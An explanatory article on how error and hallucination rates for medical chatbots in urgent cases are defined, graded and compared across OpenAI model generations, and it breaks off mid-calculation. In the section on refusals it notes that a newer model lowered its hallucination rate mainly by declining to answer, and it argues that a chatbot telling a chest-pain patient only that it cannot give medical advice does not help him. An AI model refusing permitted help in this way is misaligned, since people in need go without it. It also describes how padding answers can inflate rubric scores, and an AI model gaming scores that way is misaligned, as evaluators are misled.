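# Hallucination in urgent medical situations: how error rates are measured and how they changed across model generations

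## What counts as a hallucination, and what else goes wrong in an urgent case

In research on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the material the model had to work from. Medical researchers often use the word for almost anything wrong with a chatbot's answer. That is a poor habit for urgent questions, because an answer can harm someone with chest pain even if every fact it states is true.

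Published error rates for urgent questions vary widely. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, reported an error rate of 0.4% for its model GPT-5 on a set of "urgent" test conversations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health, the company's consumer health service, recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Neither figure is a hallucination rate. The OpenAI figure is easily mistaken for one because OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the model, shows it beside a separate hallucination result. On the urgent set, OpenAI counted failures to "appropriately inform the user" where the stakes were high and the situation possibly ambiguous, and an answer can fail in that way without inventing anything.

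### One message and two replies

Suppose a 58-year-old man messages a chatbot one evening. He has had tightness across his chest for forty minutes, it spreads into his left arm, and he is sweating. He asks whether it can wait. A doctor who read the message would want him in an emergency department immediately.

The first reply contains ten factual claims. Nine are correct, including that chest tightness can come from the heart, that acid reflux can feel much the same, and that smoking raises the risk. The tenth gives the dose of aspirin to chew in a suspected heart attack as 3,000 mg, roughly ten times what emergency guidance recommends. The reply ends with advice to see a doctor tomorrow.

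The second reply has the dose right and is otherwise identical, down to the advice about tomorrow.

### False, or unsupported

*Hallucination* has two main senses, which *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes. A factuality hallucination is a false claim about the world, whatever text the model was working from. A faithfulness hallucination is output that does not agree with a given source, even if the output is true. An error in the aspirin dose would be the first kind, because there is no source document and a checker looks the dose up in a guideline. The second kind could occur once the man reaches hospital, if a doctor writes a note and a model summarises it. If the summary lists a cholesterol drug that the note never mentions, that is a faithfulness hallucination even if he does take the drug.

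Researchers can choose how strictly to apply this definition. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency physicians compare summaries with the original notes. They counted as a hallucination any information that was not in the note, including advice on when to return to the emergency department, which a doctor may well have given aloud but not written down. They classed statements that contradicted the note separately, as an "inaccuracy", so their hallucination rate excludes errors such as a summary reporting a positive result on an eye-movement examination that the doctor had recorded as negative.

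Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define "hallucination" differently, as text that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. They treat falsehood about the world as a separate problem of factuality. By their definition, a model that gives an outdated dose because the guideline was revised after its training ended is wrong but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful to developers because the two problems have different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when unsure reduces fabrication but does not add to the model's knowledge. But the man with the tight chest gets the same wrong dose either way, and a physician grading the answer cannot inspect the training data to tell which error occurred.

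Other researchers define hallucination more broadly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls medical hallucination a still-evolving umbrella term and proposes seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) counts incomplete chains of reasoning as hallucinations. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), an audit of custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, also counts incomplete and irrelevant answers.

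*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the widest list, with thirteen types of medical hallucination that include wrong doses, omissions, under-triage and over-triage. The second reply to the man is a hallucination by that list, although it misstates no fact. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition of a hallucination as a convincing response that is factually incorrect. When a "hallucination rate" based on such a list falls, readers also cannot tell whether the new model gives fewer wrong doses or misses fewer emergencies.

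### Harm without a false statement

An omission is clinically relevant information that an answer or summary leaves out. Checking for omissions is fairly straightforward when there is a source document. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which is about instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts information that is in the reference text and necessary for safe care but missing from the model's version. A chat message has no reference text, so someone must first decide what a complete answer would include.

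In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. They judged both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of omitting a right one. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems, yet a test that counts only false statements would give it a perfect score. The cases were written consultations, not emergencies, so the 80% figure should not be assumed to apply to emergencies such as chest pain.

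*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. It scores harm from omission separately from harm from commission (doing or saying the wrong thing). Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 on its scale across the six models, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for commission. Anthropic's Opus graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, with the lowest omission score, so the gap between the two kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the ranking of the models.

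An escalation failure is an answer that does not make clear that urgent care is or may be needed. This is usually the omission that matters most in an emergency. Both replies to the man are escalation failures.

Triage is the decision about how soon, and where, a patient needs care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the reference judgement calls for, and over-triage means advising more. Ramaswamy and colleagues used four levels:

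- monitor at home
- see a doctor within weeks
- see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- go to the emergency department

"See a doctor tomorrow" falls on the third level and the man belongs on the fourth, so both replies under-triage him by one level. If he had only strained a muscle, sending an ambulance would have been over-triage. The two errors are not equally harmful. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, under-triage risks late recognition of life-threatening illness and avoidable death. Over-triage diverts staff and beds to people who need them less and adds to crowding, which also worsens outcomes.

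A reply can pass a check for escalation advice and still give the wrong triage level. Suppose the second reply also told the man to call an ambulance if the pain spreads or he starts to sweat. He is already sweating, but a grader checking whether the reply makes clear that urgent care may be needed could now pass it. If the test allows only one triage level, the answer is still recorded as "tomorrow". Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health pick one level, and they acknowledge that this does not capture the hedged, conditional advice it might give in an open conversation.

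The second reply is also realistic. When given a written case of worsening asthma, ChatGPT Health correctly identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

| Measure | First reply: wrong dose, "tomorrow" | Second reply: facts right, "tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual claims | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Answer with at least one factual error | Yes | No |
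| Makes clear that he may need urgent care | No | No |
| Triage level | One level too low | One level too low |

### How a reply becomes a rate

An error rate depends on what is counted. A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are wrong, and a response-level rate is the share of whole answers with at least one error. A reply with one wrong claim out of ten counts as one error in ten claims, but also as one wrong answer. If each claim had the same independent chance p of being wrong, an answer with n claims would contain an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, that is about 10% for an answer with ten claims and about 40% for a conversation of five such answers. Real errors cluster, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why the same model can have a low claim-level rate and a much higher response-level rate.

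The number of claims in a reply also depends on how the grader divides it. "Chew 3,000 mg of aspirin now" can count as one claim or as three (the drug, the dose, and the way to take it). If the grader splits the first reply into twenty claims, its error rate halves.

In OpenAI's general factuality tests, the claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, while the response-level rate counts only major ones, so the two rates differ in both unit and severity. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports the average share of unsupported claims in a note and the share of notes with hallucinations. A note counts as having hallucinations under a strict rule if any claim is unsupported, and under a relaxed rule if more than 5% of claims are. A note with one unsupported claim in thirty would therefore count under the strict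 rule but not the relaxed one.

Whether a study counts sentences or whole summaries can alone account for much of the variation in reported hallucination rates for clinical summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained a hallucination. Williams and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 42% of GPT-4's summaries. The tasks and systems also differed, but the two percentages would differ widely even on identical text. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, says that hallucination rates in the literature range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

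An error rate also depends on the denominator. The 52% for ChatGPT Health is 33 of the 64 answers that concerned clear emergencies. Out of all 960 answers in the study, those 33 would be about 3%. The right denominator for someone having an emergency is 64. The mix of cases also affects how well a crude rule scores. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would be right half the time and never under-triage anyone.

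Refusals also complicate the count. On SimpleQA, a test of short general-knowledge questions, OpenAI reported almost equal accuracy for o4-mini (24%) and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%), yet the hallucination rate fell from 75% to 26%, mostly because the newer model declined to answer more often. That is a clear improvement for trivia questions, but a chatbot that tells the man with the tight chest only that it cannot give medical advice has not helped him, even though it has made no false medical claim.

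Some error rates give more weight to severe errors, while others count all errors equally. Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors increasing weights. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 44% of the hallucinations were significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or management. Counting only these lowers the hallucination rate from 1.47% of sentences to about 0.65%. Clinicians do not always agree on which errors are serious. Twelve reviewers working with Farrow and colleagues agreed that wrong doses could change a patient's care, but most thought over-triage was unlikely to hurt anyone.

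Finally, hallucination rates depend on what counts as correct, and changing that standard can affect a rate more than changing the model. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check notes written from 100 consultations. When told to flag every claim not explicitly stated in the conversation, the model produced a hallucination rate of 35.2%. When told to accept paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, and given medical reference data, it produced a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%, though similar averages do not prove that they and the model flagged the same claims. If a patient describes chest tightness, arm pain and sweating and the note reads "suspected heart attack", only the strict rule counts that as a hallucination. The study comes from Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so has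 an interest in the lower figure.

OpenAI's grader for general factuality, a language model with web access, agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Even if that is right, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the small error rates being measured.

Many medical tests use a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer meets or fails, and a rubric can measure only what its writers foresaw. Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers and found that criteria often covered under-triage, while wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least. A physician writing criteria for the man's message would certainly require the answer to send him to emergency care, but would be much less likely to include a criterion about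 the aspirin dose. If the first reply ended with "call an ambulance now" instead, it would probably pass, even with the 3,000 mg dose still in it.

### The model generations

A model generation here means a released model and its successor in the same role. These are the main OpenAI models in the comparisons from 2022 to 2026:

| Model | Released | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Model behind the first ChatGPT |
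| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Successor to GPT-3.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Fast general model |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering |
| gpt-5-main | August 2025 | Successor to GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | Successor to o3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 (staged release) | OpenAI's flagship model |

GPT-5 has two main models, so the measured improvement depends on which models are compared. OpenAI states that errors on its urgent set fell more than 50-fold from GPT-4o and more than 8-fold from o3. The 8-fold figure compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. The 50-fold figure also includes the change from a fast model to a reasoning model.

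ChatGPT Health, launched on 7 January 2026, is not in the table because it is a product, not a model. OpenAI can change the underlying system without changing the product's name, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it at a single point in time.

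## How developers' tests turn an answer into an error rate

OpenAI measures error rates in two ways. In rubric scoring, a grader compares an answer with criteria that physicians wrote for the conversation. In claim checking, a model splits the answer into factual claims and looks each one up. The 0.4% rate for urgent conversations and the health hallucination rate beside it in the GPT-5 system card both come from rubric scoring. OpenAI used claim checking only on general ChatGPT conversations and general-knowledge prompts, so the card contains no claim-level error rate for medical answers.

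### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations, has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 scoring criteria, and 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Most of the conversations are synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026), an independent collection of medical tests, reports that a language model generated them from doctors' lists. The developers then filtered them for relevance, realism and self-consistency before doctors wrote the criteria. A generated message about chest pain may well be tidier than one a frightened person would write.

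Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. For each criterion, it reads the conversation and the answer and returns "met" or "not met". According to *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), an adaptation of part of HealthBench for Japan, the score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total. A model's overall score is the average across conversations, kept between 0 and 1.

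Here is an invented rubric for the man with the tight chest, with verdicts on the second reply (right dose, "see a doctor tomorrow"):

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Not met |
| Explains that the symptoms may come from the heart | +6 | Met |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +4 | Not met |
| Uses language a layperson can follow | +3 | Met |
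| Suggests that he can wait until tomorrow | −8 | Met |

The positive criteria add up to 23 points. The reply earns 6 + 3 − 8 = 1 point, so it scores about 4%. If the physician had not thought of the last criterion, the reply would have scored 9/23, or 39%, even though it would still leave him at home. A HealthBench score is not an error rate, because points for good qualities can offset the penalty for a dangerous one.

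HealthBench Consensus comes closer to giving an error rate. It has 3,671 conversations and only 34 kinds of criterion, which cover critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care. According to AiNews, a criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it was appropriate there. Developers can then report how often answers fail a particular criterion, and clear language does not offset a failure. HealthBench Hard, a different selection, has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

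### What "Urgent" and "Hard Hallucinations" measure

The GPT-5 card reports three error rates built from these sets. The 0.4% rate of failing to inform the user appropriately comes from HealthBench Consensus Urgent, a subset of Consensus. HealthBench Hard Hallucinations, drawn from conversations in both Hard and Consensus, measures hallucinations in difficult health conversations. The third subset measures failure to adjust for local conditions, such as which diseases are common or what care people can access.

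Hard Hallucinations is still scored by rubric, so the grader applies criteria that physicians agreed on beforehand and does not search the answer for every false statement. The set consists of conversations that the models of early 2025 handled badly, and a later model may not share their weaknesses. This selection could explain some, though probably not most, of the eightfold fall in hallucinations that OpenAI reported between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

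OpenAI states that at least two physicians validated each example in these subsets. In Consensus, this kind of validation means checking whether a criterion suits the conversation, so it does not show that two physicians read GPT-5's answer and agreed that it passed.

The card's text does not give the subset sizes, the confidence intervals or the list of which of the 34 criteria count as urgent, all of which a reader would need to judge the 0.4%. Subset size matters a lot at such low rates. If the urgent set produced 250 graded answers, 0.4% is one failure, with a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 2.2%. If it produced 1,000, 0.4% is four failures, with an interval of about 0.1% to 1.0%.

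The comparison with o3 is even less certain. If each model gave 250 answers, an eightfold fall would mean eight failures by o3 and one by GPT-5. If the answers were independent, those counts would be compatible with anything from a slight improvement to one of several hundred-fold. With 1,000 answers per model, the range would narrow to between about threefold and thirtyfold. GPT-5 very probably did better than o3 on these conversations, but the card doesn't show how precise "8-fold" is. It also doesn't show how precise the result is for the local-conditions subset, where OpenAI no longer detected any failures by gpt-5-thinking. No failures in 250 answers would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

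OpenAI also describes each subset's rate as an average of the relevant results in the HealthBench paper, but doesn't explain how it weights them. Suppose one criterion has 1,000 answers and a 0.1% failure rate, and another has 50 answers and a 2% failure rate. A simple average of the two rates is 1.05%, but pooling the answers gives 0.19%.

### Whether the grader agrees with physicians

To check GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of the Consensus criteria. The verdicts cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed them independently. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. They disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, even though other physicians had already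 agreed that the criteria were appropriate.

OpenAI reported the grader's agreement with physicians as a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines the share of real cases a grader finds with the share of its flagged cases that are real. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with a similar design, uses macro F1 because that score is less affected than raw agreement when one label is more common than the other. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with the HealthBench physicians 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

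Suppose physicians mark 23 of 100 verdicts as "not met", and the grader marks 24 as "not met", 13 of them correctly. The grader agrees with the physicians on 79 verdicts but misses 10 of the 23 failures. Its macro F1 is 0.71, which matches GPT-4.1's 0.709 after rounding. Other patterns give the same value, so the published figure is not enough to identify which one applies to GPT-4.1.

OpenAI defends the grader by arguing that physicians agree with one another no better. According to the summary in *Health-SCORE* (2026), which uses the same grader, GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes, and argue that the grader's 0.709 therefore mostly reflects a limit set by the physicians' own disagreement.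 Their data support this fairly well. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians cut disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. But 94% of the combinations had exactly two verdicts, so when physicians disagreed, there was usually no majority to indicate who was right.

A grader that is as reliable as a physician can still produce a misleading error rate. If t is the true share of failing answers, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, then

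observed error rate = s × t + f × (1 − t).

When the observed rate is 0.4%, f cannot be much above 0.4%, so the grader is clearly not too harsh on the urgent set, but it could be too lenient. If it catches 13 of 23 failures, as in the example above, the true rate is about 0.7%. If it catches one in five, the true rate is 2%. This difference matters to a developer comparing two good models, but it is far too small to explain the 52% under-triage that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. If the true rate were 52%, the grader would have to miss more than 99% of failures to produce an observed rate of 0.4%. The two figures must differ mainly because the tests used different cases and defined failure differently.

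The grader may also do better on recent models than 0.709 implies. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of combinations with low-quality answers, but on only 1.9% of those where nearly all the verdicts were favourable. If newer models mostly give clearly good answers, the grader has fewer borderline verdicts to get wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that some of this difference in disagreement is automatic, because they measured quality and disagreement from the same verdicts.

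Hisada and colleagues tested other graders against a stricter standard. Physicians judged 997 criteria for existing model answers, and the researchers then resolved the disagreements. The nine grader configurations reached an F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 against the resolved verdicts, while physicians reached 0.756 against each other. These scores don't show that the models grade better than doctors, because each physician was compared with another physician who also made mistakes, not with the resolved verdicts. Two physicians who are each right 86% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on about 76% of verdicts, which is about the rate Hisada and colleagues observed. An individual physician may therefore be roughly as close to the resolved verdicts as the better models are.

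### Objections to the rubrics

A poor criterion can produce a bad result even when the grader applies it faithfully. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which proposes rubrics that a computer can execute, argues that a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" is too vague because the judge must decide what "appropriately" means. Graders could disagree, for example, about a reply that tells the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance if he starts to sweat.

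Borgohain and Mariathas's results suggest that better wording of the criteria would not help much. Which criterion the physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, though the 34 criteria may be too alike to show how much a very precise one would help. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of verdicts when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. Still, missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

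OpenAI describes the situations in its urgent set as potentially ambiguous. If the ambiguity comes from information the user left out, these are the conversations where physicians are most likely to disagree about whether an answer was good enough.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench's points because physicians weighted the criteria by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one above another and without a formal link to clinical guidelines or the strength of the evidence. *GAPS* promotes its own alternative, rubrics generated automatically from guidelines. The complaint about weights matters less for an error rate based on single criteria, but the lack of a link to guidelines affects both that rate and the points-based score.

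Hisada and colleagues provide the most concrete evidence of faulty criteria. Their physicians reviewed 79 HealthBench conversations line by line, and more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics and were unrelated to Japan. Some criteria had the wrong sign, including one that subtracted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. One rubric both added 7 points and subtracted 10 for stopping a medication. The 79 conversations were not a random sample, so this finding can't be used to estimate a defect rate for HealthBench as a whole. Several physicians also did a further check of the Consensus criteria.

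The right rubric also depends on where the patient is. One of the conversations, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about acute chest pain. Hisada and colleagues graded one answer, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. It scored 0.51 under a plain Japanese translation of the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised the answer for not mentioning aspirin, and 0.84 under a version adapted for Japan. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling emergency services. With the adapted criterion, 48 passed because they gave the right number, and the other six still advised an ambulance or the emergency department. The original criterion was reasonable for a patient in Brazil, but using its translation in Japan would have produced a 100% failure rate on the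 most important instruction.

The best reply to the critics is that these item-level errors barely affected the order of the models. The rank correlation between the translated and adapted versions was 0.82. Errors in individual criteria tend to affect all models alike and partly cancel out in an average, so HealthBench can be decent for finding out which of two models is better but poor for measuring how often either one fails a patient. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, a researcher who works on a separate set of medical tests called MedHELM, also called grading against physicians' criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

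Verdicts also vary a little when the grading is repeated. When Hisada and colleagues' main grader judged the same answers a second time against the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the leading models, and it recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test of conversations with clinicians, for measuring further progress. That advice is sensible, but a test built on clinicians' questions is a weaker guide to how models respond when a member of the public describes chest pain.

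### Why longer answers score higher, and the correction for it

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. If the second reply to the man added a paragraph on risk factors, what paramedics do and what to pack for hospital, it might earn several more points without being safer. Extra text can also meet negative criteria, but a model that writes carefully gains more points than it loses. Developers could raise a model's score by making its answers wordier.

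This may partly explain why doctors did badly on the test. The Decoder reports that in a comparison using models from September 2024, doctors writing without AI help scored lowest. OpenAI itself cautioned that doctors do not usually write chat-style answers to medical questions. A doctor might naturally reply to the man in two sentences, and those could be exactly what he needs.

In the Astra card OpenAI adjusts scores to a standard length of 2,000 characters. Longer answers lose points for every additional 500 characters, and shorter ones gain at the same rate:

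adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length − 2,000) / 500

The penalty is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on Hard, 1.47 on Professional and 0.20 on Consensus, all on a scale of 0 to 100. On HealthBench the adjustment is enough to reverse the order of GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Average length in characters | 2,313 | 1,760 |
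| Adjustment | −2.99 × 313/500 = −1.9 | +2.99 × 240/500 = +1.4 |
| Adjusted score | 56.5 | 58.3 |

After adjustment for length, Astra goes from 1.5 points behind to 1.8 points ahead. Neither ranking is definitive, because the raw scores reward padding and the adjusted scores treat 500 characters the same in every answer, whether they contain filler or the signs of a stroke. The adjustment also rewards short answers regardless of what they leave out. An answer of 1,000 characters gains about 6 points on HealthBench.

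The length penalty on Consensus is only a fifth of a point for 500 extra characters, so verbosity probably had little effect on GPT-5's error rate in the urgent conversations, which are a subset of Consensus. But at an error rate of 0.4%, a fifth of a point would be half the total, and the penalty for Consensus as a whole may not fit the urgent conversations. OpenAI's description of the health results in the GPT-5 card mentions no length adjustment, so its HealthBench scores can't be safely compared with the adjusted ones in the Astra card.

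Test settings also affect scores. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. It was right to publish the correction, but outsiders would have struggled to find the mistake from the published scores alone.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim checking needs no rubric, so it can in principle catch errors that no physician anticipated. The GPT-5 card describes two versions. In the first, a language model with web access identified major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. In the second, OpenAI used its o3 model to check answers to prompts from two public tests: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of well-known people. OpenAI published the full instructions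 for the second version.

The o3 procedure works as follows:

1. o3 reads the prompt and the answer and lists every relevant factual claim as a self-contained sentence. It lists repeated claims only once.
2. A program divides the claims into groups of ten.
3. For each group, another instance of o3 searches the web, with at most three searches per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure. It has to give its reasoning and supporting evidence.
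4. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong.

In the third step, the checker should not count an error if o3 distorted a claim while listing it and the evidence contradicts the distorted version but not the original answer.

OpenAI does not explain in the card how it counts "unsure" claims. If an answer has eight true claims, one false and one unsure, the error rate is 10% when unsure claims count as acceptable, 11% when they are excluded, and 20% when they count as errors. Medical claims may well be rated "unsure" often, since guidelines differ between countries and change over time.

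In the first reply to the man, this procedure would have a good chance of finding the 3,000 mg aspirin dose, which many rubrics would miss. But o3 might leave the dose off its list if it treated "chew 3,000 mg" as an instruction. The procedure would not catch "see a doctor tomorrow", because that is advice and OpenAI's instructions direct o3 to real-world facts about such things as news, people, places and events. Claim checking also misses information that a reply leaves out.

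Extra paragraphs raise a rubric score. In claim checking, they make the answer more likely to contain at least one error, but they can lower the error rate per claim if the added claims are safe and obvious.

OpenAI tested Astra's factuality differently, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The test measures whether Astra makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce hallucinations, so the error rates should be much higher than in normal use. The rates also can't be compared with those in the GPT-5 card.

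### Testing the 75% agreement

OpenAI's grader agreed with human checkers 75% of the time in the first version of the procedure, which was for ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI gives no such figure for the o3 procedure. It defends the grader by saying that when the grader and the human checkers disagreed, the grader tended to catch more real errors.

That is plausible. A tired person with a browser can easily accept a wrong date or dose that sounds right, while a model can search for every claim. But the 75% agreement is weak evidence by itself, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many of the claims were false. If the grader and a human each marked 10% of claims as false at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). So 75% would be poor on an ordinary mix of mostly true claims, but fairly good on a sample where half the claims were false and chance agreement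 was 50%. OpenAI does not describe the sample.

The case for the grader's accuracy depends mostly on the inspection of disagreements. OpenAI gives no numbers for that inspection, and "tends to" could describe a grader that misjudges 10% of claims or one that misjudges 1%. Suppose 25 of 100 claims produce disagreements, and assume generously that the grader is right about the other 75. It then misjudges 10% of all claims if it is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, 5% if it is right in 20, and 1% if it is right in 24.

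Inspecting only the disagreements also leaves out errors that both sides missed. These are likely to be plausible errors, such as a dose that is correct for a different drug. A grader that finds more real errors may also raise more false alarms, since flagging more claims usually increases both. It is unclear whether the people who inspected the disagreements knew which verdict came from the grader, or whether any of the human checkers had medical training.

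When a grader wrongly flags true claims, it adds roughly the same amount to every model's observed error rate, which makes an improvement between models look smaller than it is. Suppose the true share of false claims falls from 10% to 2%, and the grader catches 90% of false claims but wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The observed rate falls from 13.5% to 6.7%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a twofold one. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking's claim-level error rate was 65% lower than o3's. The grader could have understated this difference if its own error rates were the same for both models, or overstated it if the newer model's remaining errors were subtler and the grader missed more of them. Outsiders could check which happened if they had a published sample of claims with the grader's verdicts, the human verdicts and the final rulings. For medical answers, clinicians should make those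 rulings.

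## What developers reported from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI published the most detailed error rates available for urgent health conversations, covering seven models from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking. In its 2026 cards, it reported HealthBench scores and claim-checking results on high-stakes prompts. The HealthBench scores have barely changed since GPT-5, except on the newer test for clinicians, but the claim-checking results have improved a lot.

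### The August 2025 error rates

These are the failure rates from OpenAI's chart for the urgent, hallucination and local-conditions subsets. The chart includes o1 (the reasoning model before o3) and o4-mini (a smaller model OpenAI released alongside o3).

| Model | Urgent errors | Hard hallucinations | Failures to adjust for local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| o1 | 18.5% | 11.1% | 7.1% |
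| o4-mini | 11.2% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 3.4% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-5-main | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1.4% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's claims of "over 50x" and "over 8x" fewer urgent errors come from the first column. GPT-4o's 20.6% divided by gpt-5-thinking's 0.4% is 51.5, and o3's 3.4% divided by 0.4% is 8.5. The 0.4% is rounded and could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, so the first ratio, calculated from the chart alone, could be between about 46 and 59.

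The other two GPT-5 models improved less over the models they replaced. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, errors in urgent situations fell about 11-fold and hallucinations fell about fourfold. From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, the reductions were about 8-fold and threefold.

The 0.4% rate also doesn't describe ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI says a router in ChatGPT chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on factors such as the conversation's type and complexity and whether the user asked it to think hard. If the router sent 80% of urgent messages to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, the combined error rate would be about 1.5%. Once users reached their usage limits, mini versions of the models took over. The chart has no rate for gpt-5-main-mini, the smaller version of the fast model, which might have answered a user who described chest tightness after reaching the limit.

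Urgent error and hallucination rates did not move together before GPT-5. From o1 to o3, urgent errors fell from 18.5% to 3.4%, while hallucinations rose from 11.1% to 12.9%. The rise may be due to chance, since a 1.8-point difference would be well within the margin of error if each model gave 500 answers, as assumed here. But hallucinations clearly did not fall nearly as much as urgent errors. From GPT-4o to o1, by contrast, hallucinations fell by almost a third and urgent errors by only a tenth.

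This makes sense if telling people to get help is largely a habit developers can train, separate from the model's medical knowledge. A hallucination rate is also a poor substitute for an urgent-error rate. Of the four models before GPT-5, o1 had the lowest hallucination rate but the second-highest urgent-error rate.

### How precise "over 50x" is

OpenAI did not give the size of the urgent subset. If it had 500 examples and each model gave one graded answer per example, an error rate of 0.4% would mean two errors.

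The exact 95% interval for two errors in 500 is about 0.05% to 1.4%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more errors if the true rate were 0.05%, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were 1.4%. GPT-4o's 20.6% would be 103 errors in 500, with an interval of about 17% to 24%.

For the ratio, consider the 105 errors that the two models made between them. Two of those came from gpt-5-thinking, and the exact 95% interval for its share of the errors, q, is about 0.23% to 6.7%. Because both models answered the same number of conversations, the ratio of their error rates is

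(1 − q) / q

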